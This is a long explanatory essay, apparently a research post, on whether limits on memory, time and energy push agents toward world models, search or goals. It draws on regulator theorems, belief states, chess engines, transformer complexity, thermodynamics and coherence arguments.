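*The Internal Model Principle*, an explainer written during a Dovetail fellowship, gives the usual formulation, that a feedback regulator "must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment", but cautions that "every word needs a footnote". In the example, the environment is only the source of the disturbance, and the model is one number plus the rule that this number stays constant. The controller contains no description of the room. It would work just as well in a room that lost heat twice as fast, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if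 someone switched the unit off.

By the definitions in the first section, the integrator comes close to having a world model. A simple function, d = 25z, recovers the disturbance d from its memory z, and changing z changes the controller's output. But at rest the output is −d, so anyone could read the disturbance just as easily from the output, and Li and colleagues wanted to exclude such cases. The integrator also has no information about the effects of actions, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

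### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Later versions of the principle cover nonlinear systems but require strong assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) spells them out. The controller must eventually bring the plant and environment into a target state and keep them there. From then on, it must run without reacting to the plant. Each state of the environment must also correspond to exactly one state of the whole system.

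The integrator approximately meets these conditions, because z stops changing when x reaches 0 and each d corresponds to a single z. Many good controllers don't meet them. For example, if random disturbances affect the room's temperature and the aim is to keep it within a degree of the target, the controller has to keep reacting. Baltieri and colleagues also find it hard to give any reason for requiring exactly one state of the whole system for each state of the environment.

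They then show that one can read the controller's state as a belief. The belief is the set of all environment states compatible with the controller's present state, with no probabilities attached. When z is 0.2, the set contains only d = 5. As the environment changes, the controller changes in step with it, and so does the belief. This is a special case of Bayesian filtering, the standard method for tracking a hidden state from a stream of observations. It is a strange case because the controller has stopped reacting to the observations, so they never affect the belief.

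Four of the same researchers removed the extra assumptions later that year in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Their agent acts according to its internal state and updates that state after each sensor reading. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states are good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of good combinations is one the system never leaves once inside. In each of its states, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that this set pairs with that agent state. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that each new belief includes every environment state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading. It may also include states that have been ruled out, because the agent is allowed to forget.

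For example, a thermostat with one bit of memory switches its heater off when it reads 21 degrees and on when it reads 19. The room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. Starting from 19 with the heater on, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on, always within the good range of 19 to 21. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the temperature is 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, the only possible temperature is 21. The thermostat then switches to "off", and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21.

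The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has a single state and therefore a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but they call the doorstop's model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. They also insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, since another observer could choose a different good set and attribute different beliefs. This answers the commenter's point about thermostats, but the theorem assumes no limit on size, memory or time, so it gives no reason to expect a detective to contain anything more than a doorstop does.

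### What a bit of observation buys

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, ask how much better a controller can do by observing the system than by acting blind. A system starts in a random state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system ends up in a state X′. The mutual information I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C) is the number of bits that someone would learn about the starting state by seeing the action. It is zero for a blind controller. The result is that

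H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the state.

The bound is easiest to understand through an idea in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2001). A controller that observes is like a collection of blind controllers, one for each action, each handling only the states in which the observing controller takes that action. Before the action, the average entropy within these groups of states is H(X | C), which equals H(X) − I(X; C). No blind controller can reduce the entropy of its group by more than B, so the final entropy is at least H(X) − I(X; C) − B.

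In the simplest example, the system is a random bit and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. The controller can't reduce the uncertainty at all without looking at the bit, but if it looks, it can flip the bit whenever it is 1, which removes the full bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd also apply the bound to chaotic systems. If small errors double at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

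*When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* (2025) uses a guessing game as its example. A computer picks a random string of five bits, and a player enters a five-bit string too. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player tries to minimize the entropy of the printed string. A player who sees none of the bits can do no better than to always enter, say, 11111, which doubles the probability of 00000. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and guess 1 for the rest.

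| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the printed string | Reduction from 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

Seeing the first bit gains the player less than a tenth of a bit, and seeing the fifth gains almost three. That doesn't break the bound, which limits the total reduction, not the gain from each extra bit. A player can also waste information. One who sees all five bits and enters the opposite string never gets a match, so they do worse than the blind player.

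The bound applies only to what a controller achieves beyond the best a blind controller could do. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the incoming sound, but noise-cancelling headphones have to measure it. Mutual information is also much less than a world model. A table that lists a move for each observation has plenty of it, because its moves depend on the state. Entropy can be low whichever outcome is likely, so the bound doesn't cover steering towards a particular one. That also takes information, and *Goal Directed Optimisation Requires Information* proves a parallel bound, with a correction term, for agents that push the outcome towards a chosen target distribution.

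### A memory that must serve any task

None of these results requires a regulator to build anything resembling a model inside itself. Wentworth's second repair of the good regulator theorem does, by adding a delay. The regulator receives data X, stores a summary M in memory, and then loses access to X. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and it must choose its action from M and Y alone. Its performance depends on the hidden state S, the action and the task.

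Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is S, which is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. The data X are the results of ten flips. Someone then offers the regulator a ticket, at price Y, that pays £1 if the coin favours heads. The regulator must buy or refuse.

Ten flips can produce 1,024 different sequences, but the order of the flips is irrelevant. After h heads, the odds that the coin favours heads are 1.5^(2h−10) to 1, so there are only 11 different posteriors. If two sequences have the same number of heads, the best decision is the same at every price. Distinguishing between them can never improve a decision, so the smallest sufficient memory stores nothing that separates them.

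The memory must distinguish six heads from seven if the prices vary enough. Six heads make it 69% likely that the coin favours heads, and seven make it 84% likely. At a price of 75 pence, the regulator should therefore refuse after six heads and buy after seven. If there is a possible price between each posterior and the next, ten prices in all, confusing any two posteriors will sometimes lead to a bad decision. The smallest sufficient memory therefore has exactly one state for each posterior, which takes 4 bits instead of the 10 needed to store the raw data.

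Wentworth's general proof follows the same two steps. Data that give the same posterior have the same optimal strategy, so the smallest memory does not distinguish them. Data that give different posteriors must be kept distinct if, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one possible task. M is then equivalent to the posterior P(S | X). For simplicity, Wentworth assumes a single optimal strategy, but argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

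The memory limit forces the regulator to summarise. Without it, the regulator could store all ten flips and work out the answer after seeing the price. The variety of tasks determines how much the summary must contain. If every ticket cost 50 pence, the regulator would need only one bit, to record whether more than five flips were heads. In the maze of 100 cells, the map was worth its length only when there were many targets. The delay is also essential, because a regulator that knew the price in advance could store its decision instead of a summary of the flips.

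This conclusion is stronger than that of any other theorem here, because the system itself contains the posterior and uses it to choose actions. The posterior is also a *belief state*, the summary of the past needed for prediction, which people outside control theory reach in other ways. But the theorem doesn't determine how the memory encodes the posterior. Li and colleagues require that a simple function can recover it, and such a function might not exist because the 11 codes could be in a scrambled order. The model also describes how things are, not what actions would do.

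The theorem does not constrain the rest of the regulator either. With 11 memory states and ten prices, a table of 110 entries, each either "buy" or "refuse", makes every decision perfectly. The regulator never searches, and its task comes from outside, so it needs no goal of its own.

One reader commented that, if Wentworth is right, neural networks trained on complex open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". The theorem makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it, because it assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and training guarantees neither. Small departures from these assumptions can change what the memory has to hold. The probability that the coin favours heads is 1.7% after no heads and 3.8% after one. A regulator that merged these two cases would lose at most about two pence on a ticket, and only when the price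 fell between the ticket's values in the two cases. With less memory, or a task that tolerates larger errors, the regulator can merge more cases, gradually replacing the posterior with a few rough categories.

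## What limits on memory, time and energy each favour, 1989 to 2025

A small memory favours agents that summarise their past, while a deadline favours agents that plan beforehand and store the results. A limit on sequential steps rules out long chains of reasoning but allows any amount of parallel computation. By physical law, keeping useless memories also uses a minimum amount of energy, though far too little to matter in present computers.

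### Histories with the same future

In a *partially observed* problem, the agent can't see everything about its environment that matters. It could store its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Or it could store a belief state b, which gives each hidden state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summing over all s.

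The sum predicts the environment's state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to the states that best explain the observation. If two histories lead to the same belief, they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, whatever the agent does, so the agent loses nothing by treating them as the same.

In the previous section's coin example, 11 memory states were enough to replace 1,024 sequences, and the saving grows with the number of flips. If the coin can have any bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, the probability that the next flip is heads after h heads in 20 flips is (h + 1)/22. The agent therefore only needs to remember h, which has 21 possible values and fits into 5 bits. Storing the full history would take 20 bits, because there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories. An agent without a clock also has to remember the number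 of flips, which brings its total to 8 bits. After 1,000 flips, the number of heads fits into 10 bits, while the history takes 1,000.

James Crutchfield and Karl Young reached a similar idea in 1989 without assuming any particular hidden states. Their approach, computational mechanics, groups all the pasts that give the same probabilities for the future, and calls each group a *causal state*. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the smallest summary that predicts as well as the entire past, and the only one of that size. An agent can update this summary without returning to the raw history, because the current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025).

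The saving can be much larger than in the coin example. Imagine a machine that prints heads and tails at random, except that heads always come in runs of even length. Once a tail has appeared, a predictor needs only one bit, recording whether the current run of heads is odd or even so far. If it is odd, the next symbol must be heads. A table indexed by the last 20 symbols would need 28,656 entries, even without the sequences that can't occur, and it would still fail whenever all 20 were heads.

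These results concern prediction, but an agent also needs to know what its actions will do. Computational mechanics has an extension for this, which *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes as the smallest optimal model of how one process responds to another. Even a model that predicts well can be wrong about interventions. For example, a barometer helps predict a storm, but moving its needle won't cause one. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states support correct answers about interventions only when the system is fully observed.

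### When two bits are enough

Exact merging is less helpful in a world that keeps changing. Suppose a bird visits one of two bushes each day. The better bush has berries on 80% of days and the other on 20%, and each night there is a 5% chance that they swap. Finding berries at one bush is as strong a sign that it is the better one as finding none at the other, so the bird learns equally much wherever it goes. After each visit, an ideal Bayesian bird would multiply the odds that a given bush is the better one by 4 or by ¼, then move the probability slightly towards 50% to allow for a swap. The probability it has to store can take infinitely many values.

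A bird with one bit of memory could remember only which bush to visit. It stays after finding berries and switches after finding none, so it visits the better bush on 77% of days. With a second bit, it can also remember whether it is confident. Finding berries makes it confident. After finding none, a confident bird stays but becomes unconfident, while an unconfident bird switches bushes and remains unconfident.

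| What the bird remembers | Days at the better bush |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Which bush to visit (1 bit) | 77% |
| Which bush, and whether it is confident (2 bits) | about 84% |
| The exact probability | about 84% |

The two-bit bird chooses the same bush as the Bayesian one on more than 99% of days. Its heuristic is to leave after two failures in a row at a bush where it has eaten, and after one failure anywhere else. It never calculates a probability or stores an estimate of how often the bushes swap. But its memory still carries information about the world, because its bush is the better one 91% of the time when it is confident and 67% when it isn't.

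The Bayesian bird updates its beliefs with a formula that contains P(s′ | s, a), so a program that applies the formula explicitly has a model of how the environment changes. The two-bit bird has only a rule for moving between four memory states. A limit on memory therefore favours keeping information that predicts the future, and researchers have decoded beliefs like the Bayesian bird's from inside transformers. But when the task tolerates small errors, a tight enough limit can favour a heuristic over the full calculation.

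### Deadlines and search

A short program can be slow to run. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a program can be tiny compared with the sequence it produces, while the time and storage needed to run it grow without bound. For example, a planner's search program can be short, but if there are b possible moves at each point and it looks d moves ahead, it has about b^d sequences to consider.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Stockfish, the leading search-based chess engine, can examine over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. At that speed, looking six moves ahead would take about a second and a half, and looking ten moves ahead would take about two weeks.

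Real engines avoid most of this work by skipping moves that can't affect the choice or look unpromising. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023) gives a simple way to measure the saving, which is to find the b for which b^d equals the number of positions examined in reaching depth d. Lichess' *Stockfish 18 is here!* reports a run in which the engine reached a nominal depth of 60 after 5.48 billion positions, so b was about 1.45. Without skipping anything, the same number of positions would have covered fewer than seven moves. Even with skipping, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, so doubling the time adds less than two moves of depth.

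A player with a deadline can instead do the work in advance. Chess is a convenient test because people have built strong players of different kinds: some rely on stored answers, some on search, and some on a trained network that chooses moves without looking ahead.

### Endgame tables

An endgame table stores the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It marks the positions where a player can mate in one move, then those where every reply leads to such a position, and so on until it finds no more to mark. A program with the finished table can play perfectly by looking up the position after each legal move, without searching any further.

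Chess endgame tables grow quickly with each added piece, and a game starts with 32. The forum user dangi12012, in *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?*, lists 939 MiB for five pieces, 149 GiB for six and 16.7 TiB for seven. The programmer syzygy, in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated in 2026 that a complete eight-piece set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and said the real problem would be finding someone to host it.

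These tables are highly compressed. Lichess' *Op1* gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces, so 16.7 TiB is only about a third of a bit per position. But Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that the most compact format they compared was also the slowest to query.

Another way to save space is to leave out positions that rarely occur. In February 2026 Lichess, a free chess site, added a 63 TiB table for eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. The table covers 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that people reach in games. The restriction also makes the table easier to build, because neither blocked pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position already in the older tables.

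Search makes much of this storage unnecessary. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, six-piece tables add only 2.7 Elo points to the rating of Stockfish 15. On the Elo scale, a player 200 points ahead can expect to score about 76%. In a 50,000-game test in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), the tables made no measurable difference to Stockfish. Evidently, the engine was already finding nearly all the stored answers that mattered.

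### Search and its compiled substitutes

Stockfish combines search with a small network that evaluates positions quickly. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 and can run in a web browser. Stockfish works out most of its answers during the game, so the program can be small, but it plays much better with more time.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to reproduce the results of the chess engine Stockfish's search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. This covered 15.3 billion moves and would have taken 24 years on one processor. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to estimate the chance of winning after a given move. To play, the program ran the network on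 each legal move and picked the one with the highest estimate.

The network did more than look up stored answers. At 16 bits per parameter, it had room for only about a twenty-fifth of its training answers, unless it compressed them. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training. In a tournament among programs, its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had trained it and 2,935 for Stockfish with a second and a half per move. Against the 2,935-rated Stockfish, the network could expect to score about 2.5% of the points.

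People often describe this network as grandmaster-level because it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans in fast online games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the term "master". Online ratings run well above in-person tournament ratings, and nobody has tested such a network at slow time controls.

Later networks needed much less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network that exceeded the earlier rating with a thirtieth of the arithmetic per move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a network with 191 million parameters that can choose a move in a single pass, without evaluating the alternatives separately. They anchored their ratings to that of Ruoss and colleagues' network, which makes the figures below roughly comparable.

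| Player | What it stores | Work per move | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame tables | 16.7 TiB for seven pieces | one lookup per legal move | perfect, for positions in the table |
| Stockfish 16 | a program and a small network | 1.5 seconds of search | 2,935 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 270 million parameters | 427 billion operations | 2,299 |
| Chessformer, one pass | 191 million parameters | 7.6 billion operations | 2,374 |
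| Chessformer, comparing moves | 191 million parameters | 152 billion operations | 2,466 |

A program called "searchless" can still be searching by the definition used here. If it generates every legal move and compares the predicted results, it is searching one move ahead, and Monroe and Chalmers themselves describe this way of playing as emulating a search of depth 1. The single-pass version doesn't loop over moves in this way, though something like a search could still happen inside the network. Researchers have found evidence of look-ahead in a related network.

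Chessformer's training also relied on search, because it learned from games in which an earlier network had examined 600 positions before each move. Like the compiled Aunt Bertha, it uses the results of earlier planning, but it can generalise to positions that planning didn't cover. Miłosz and colleagues then trained it further through self-play without search. It found 81% of forced mates in four, up from 77%, but its overall strength changed little. A version they trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 points in games.

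More time still helps a great deal. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, reached 2,873 with the same number of searches. A designer can therefore use more search to make up for less stored knowledge, and the best balance depends on how much time is available.

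### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Time per decision and serial depth, the number of steps done in sequence, are different limits because a machine can do billions of operations at once. Most large language models are *transformers*, networks that process all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer input therefore increases the number of operations but not the number of sequential steps.

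Complexity theorists compare such networks with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. The proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. The total depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

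TC⁰ includes multiplying, dividing and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. But it probably excludes some tasks that look easier, such as tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles.

Each shuffle is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five cups. The obvious method applies n shuffles in order, which takes n steps. A faster method combines neighbouring pairs, using a table that gives the net effect of any two shuffles. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 shuffles need only ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with n. Nobody knows how to keep it fixed for lists of every length with a reasonable number of gates, and most theorists believe this is impossible, although they can't prove it.

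If they are right, a transformer that answers in one pass must eventually fail as the list grows. This doesn't show at what length a particular network will fail. Ten suitable layers might handle 1,024 shuffles, and a network could memorise the answers for very short lists.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) applies these results to deciding whether two points are connected in a graph, such as a maze. A planner must do this to learn whether it can reach its target. Under standard assumptions, a network can't solve this problem in one pass for graphs of every size. A network trained on one fixed maze could store the routes in its parameters, but a network that reads a new maze in its input has to work them out.

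Writing out intermediate steps, known as *chain of thought*, removes much of the restriction. After writing each token, the model runs again with that token added to its input, so each token adds another full pass of sequential computation. In the cup example, the model can write down the arrangement after every shuffle, so each step needs only one lookup in a small table.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes before answering. A logarithmic number of steps, such as 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, helps little if at all. A number proportional to the input's length is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, and so to handle the cups example. A polynomial number lets transformers solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can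 solve in polynomial time. These gains depend on a slightly idealised form of transformer.

The construction shows how text can serve as working memory. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, by writing down what the machine does at each step. It adds up the past moves to find where the machine is on the tape, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol written then.

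These theorems describe what some setting of the parameters could do, not what training finds. One pass has room for tables, heuristics and many short look-aheads in parallel, but not for a long search in which each step depends on the last, which suggests that the limit favours the first three. A model that needs such a search has to do it partly in its written steps, and some safety arguments rely on this.

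### The heat of useless memories

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computer could avoid releasing this heat by using only reversible operations, whose inputs it can reconstruct from their outputs.

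Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, connected heat with prediction. They consider a system whose state s_t responds to a changing signal x_t. Its memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between its state and the current signal. Its predictive power, I_pred, is the mutual information between its state and the next signal. When the signal changes, the average energy that the system wastes is

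W = k_B T (I_mem − I_pred),

with information measured in natural units, of which one bit is ln 2. The total over time is a minimum, because the system can waste more while it settles after each change. Still and colleagues call the difference I_mem − I_pred "nostalgia".

Suppose a sensor perfectly records a signal that is either 0 or 1, each equally often. If the next value is a fresh coin toss, the recorded bit predicts nothing and wastes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy each time. If the signal stays the same 90% of the time, the recorded bit carries 0.53 bits of information about the next value, so the minimum waste falls to 0.47 k_B T ln 2. If the signal never changes, there is no waste.

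The result favours the same economical use of memory as causal states do, since a system wastes energy by remembering what won't help it predict. But it doesn't force a system to remember anything, because a system with no memory of the signal has no nostalgia. The formula also looks only one step ahead, so a fact that will be useful next week counts as waste if it doesn't help to predict the next moment. Still and colleagues assume that the system doesn't influence the signal, which excludes any agent whose actions change what it will observe.

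The best predictor isn't always the most energy-efficient. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) models a cell's chemical sensor and finds that it predicts best when it responds about as fast as its surroundings change, but it also wastes energy at that speed. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that nostalgia, the stored information about the past that doesn't help predict the future, accounts for all the waste when the signal changes very slowly. When the signal changes faster, other losses contribute too.

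These minimum energies are negligible for present computers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules for reading one bit from main memory, which is more than a billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 50 million times that minimum, and switching a single logic gate takes between 35,000 and 35 million times. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated a gap of only a factor of a thousand, but it assumed the extreme case in which every transistor on a chip discards a bit in every cycle.

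Molecular machines may face real pressure to avoid useless information. Many of them run on ATP, which releases about 20 k_B T per molecule, so one useless bit wastes at least 3.5% of that energy. Some of these machines come close to perfect efficiency under natural conditions, as Still and colleagues point out.

A chip uses most of its energy to move data. At the 2023 figures, the arithmetic for one single-pass Chessformer move takes about 1 millijoule, while reading all its parameters from main memory once takes about 15 millijoules. A program can save energy by being small enough to stay on the chip or by reusing each parameter for many positions at once. Retrieving 64 bytes from a table in main memory takes about 2.6 billionths of a joule, hundreds of thousands of times less than the arithmetic alone. A cap on energy per decision therefore favours stored answers wherever a table can cover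 the task, much as a deadline does, although the table still has to be built and stored.

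## Whether limits force goals, 2018 to 2026

A compact summary of the world is useful for almost any purpose, so the pressures that favour one don't determine what an agent will use it for. People who expect capable AI systems to have goals of their own usually rely on other arguments. The best known is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose its money to anyone who notices the inconsistency. Newer arguments are that a stored goal saves space, and that a system tends to acquire a goal through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training makes its high-scoring behaviour more likely.

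### The money pump

An *expected-utility maximiser* picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. For example, it prefers a sure outcome worth 6 to an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5. According to the *coherence argument*, an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern must be following a dominated strategy. As Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), this means another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

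Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Madrid, Paris to Rome and Madrid to Paris, and will pay £1 to exchange a ticket for one they prefer. The traveller starts with a ticket to Madrid and £10. A dealer offers Rome, then Paris, then Madrid again, and takes £1 each time. After three swaps the traveller has the original ticket and £7. After nine, the traveller has the same ticket and £1, but would still have £10 if they had refused every offer. No utilities fit these preferences, because Madrid would need a higher utility than Paris, Paris a higher one than Rome, and Rome a higher one than Madrid.

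A very capable system presumably wouldn't fall for this. Some writers on AI risk inferred that advanced systems will act like expected-utility maximisers and will therefore consistently pursue the outcomes they favour. Shah accepts the mathematics but rejects the last step.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Utilities can be assigned to whole histories, not just to tickets and money. If the exact history in which the traveller makes nine swaps and ends up with £1 has a utility of 1, and every other history has 0, the traveller is a perfect expected-utility maximiser. The same method works for any policy, by assigning 1 to the action the policy takes after each history and 0 to all the others. A robot that only twitches clearly isn't goal-directed, so behaviour isn't goal-directed just because a utility function fits it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*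 calls this argument "technically sound" but adds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Any such connection depends on restricting what utility may be about. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth (2024) looks for non-trivial constraints in a simple setting. He begins with caches, which store the results of a computation for reuse. A cache is coherent if its entries agree with the rule that generates them. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so a Fibonacci cache that lists 5, 8 and 14 in a row is incoherent.

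An agent's choices can conflict in a similar way. Suppose an agent in the maze of 100 cells cares only about where it is after 50 moves, and can reach either a red cell or a blue cell from each of two starting points. If it goes to the red cell from one start and the blue cell from the other, it can't strictly prefer either cell. So coherence rules out some behaviour if we assume that the agent cares only about final outcomes, but assuming this comes close to assuming that the agent has a goal.

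Grace (2021) argues for a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that an agent that repairs its inconsistencies will probably become a less conflicted version of itself and is unlikely to start valuing one exact history. A traveller who notices the dealer's trick will more likely settle on a ranking of the three cities than start to value the swaps. This is plausible for agents that already have something like preferences. But a robot that follows the left wall has no preferences to repair, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to develop any.

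### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks an earlier step. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorems people often cite for this claim, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, begin with further assumptions about preferences. One is *completeness*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

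Many people seem to violate it. A second traveller can't decide between Paris and Rome, and a pound more or less wouldn't settle the choice. (If they were exactly indifferent, one pound would settle it.) They have a ticket to Paris and £10. They might swap to Rome and £10, then to Paris and £9, because neither swap looks like a change for the worse. They would then have the ticket they started with and £1 less.

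Thornley answers that the traveller can adopt a rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up Paris with £10, they refuse Paris with £9. The rule prevents the loss without requiring them to rank the two cities.

But it does require memory. A traveller who can't remember past offers could refuse every swap that isn't a clear improvement, but would miss some sure gains. Starting from Paris and £9, they would turn down Rome and £10, even if the dealer were about to offer Paris and £10 in exchange for it. A tight limit on memory therefore gives an agent some reason to have complete preferences. Defenders of the coherence argument also say that it is fair to expect complete preferences of a capable agent, and that Thornley's title depends on a narrow reading of "coherence theorem".

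The dispute is about agents' choices. Even if a theorem lets an observer *represent* an agent as maximising a utility function, it doesn't follow that the agent contains one. The 200-bit table for a single target in the maze produces coherent choices. An agent following it heads for the same cell from anywhere in the maze and can't be exploited, but no part of the table stands for the target.

### Five accounts of one lunch

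An observer who accepts that an agent has a goal still has to work out which one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour can't reveal the goal unless the observer already knows how well the agent pursues its goals. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy p(R), the only part the observer sees.

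Suppose Anna chooses salad for lunch when she is rested and cake when she is tired. Here are five pairs that produce exactly this behaviour:

| Account of Anna | Planner | Reward when rested (salad, cake) | Reward when tired (salad, cake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants salad, but chooses badly when tired | highest reward when rested, lowest when tired | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| She wants nothing | salad when rested, cake when tired, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
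| She wants exactly what she does | always the highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| She wants to avoid everything she does | always the lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| She wants cake, but chooses badly when rested | lowest reward when rested, highest when tired | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

Most people would favour the first account. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate, and an observer can construct them for any policy. The last reverses both the planner and the reward of the first, so the reversals cancel out.

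Watching Anna for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. This could be a serious problem for anyone trying to help her, because for any policy a helper adopts, there is some reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the worst possible.

Preferring the simplest candidate, the usual way to choose among so many, surprisingly fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this using description length as the measure of simplicity. A short instruction (run the planner on the reward) recovers the policy from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few instructions, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. The sensible pair is normally longer because it also has to specify which of Anna's choices are mistakes. Reversing the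 sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish an Anna who wants salad from one who wants cake.

The result is only semi-formal, because description length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would do this, and that an observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions. In Anna's case, one such assumption is that people choose worse when they are tired.

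None of this shows that compact agents lack goals. The shortest program for Anna's policy might well contain a real planner and preference for salad. The account in which she "wants nothing" would then include that whole program, with all of it labelled "planner". The paper is about what an observer can infer from behaviour, and engineers who can inspect and alter the parts of a neural network have other evidence.

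### When a stored goal saves space

Description length may still favour programs that contain a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention in passing that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than the policy does, especially if the task involves planning. In chess, a line or two can define checkmate, but the seven-piece endgame tables that record how to reach it fill terabytes. If one stored objective and a planner can replace many separate rules, a limit on program size should favour the objective.

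Suppose an agent always has the same target but faces many different mazes, whose walls it can see. A table needs 200 bits for each maze. A planner that reads the walls from its input needs 2,000 bits, plus 7 for the target, however many mazes there are. The table is therefore shorter for up to ten mazes, and the planner is shorter for eleven or more.

This argument fails in several common cases. With ten mazes or fewer, the table still takes fewer bits. If someone supplies the target along with each maze, the program can drop the 7 bits and have no goal of its own. If none of the mazes has a loop, the left-wall rule solves them in far fewer bits. Even where the argument works, nearly all of the saving comes from the planner, so it supports search at least as much as it supports goals.

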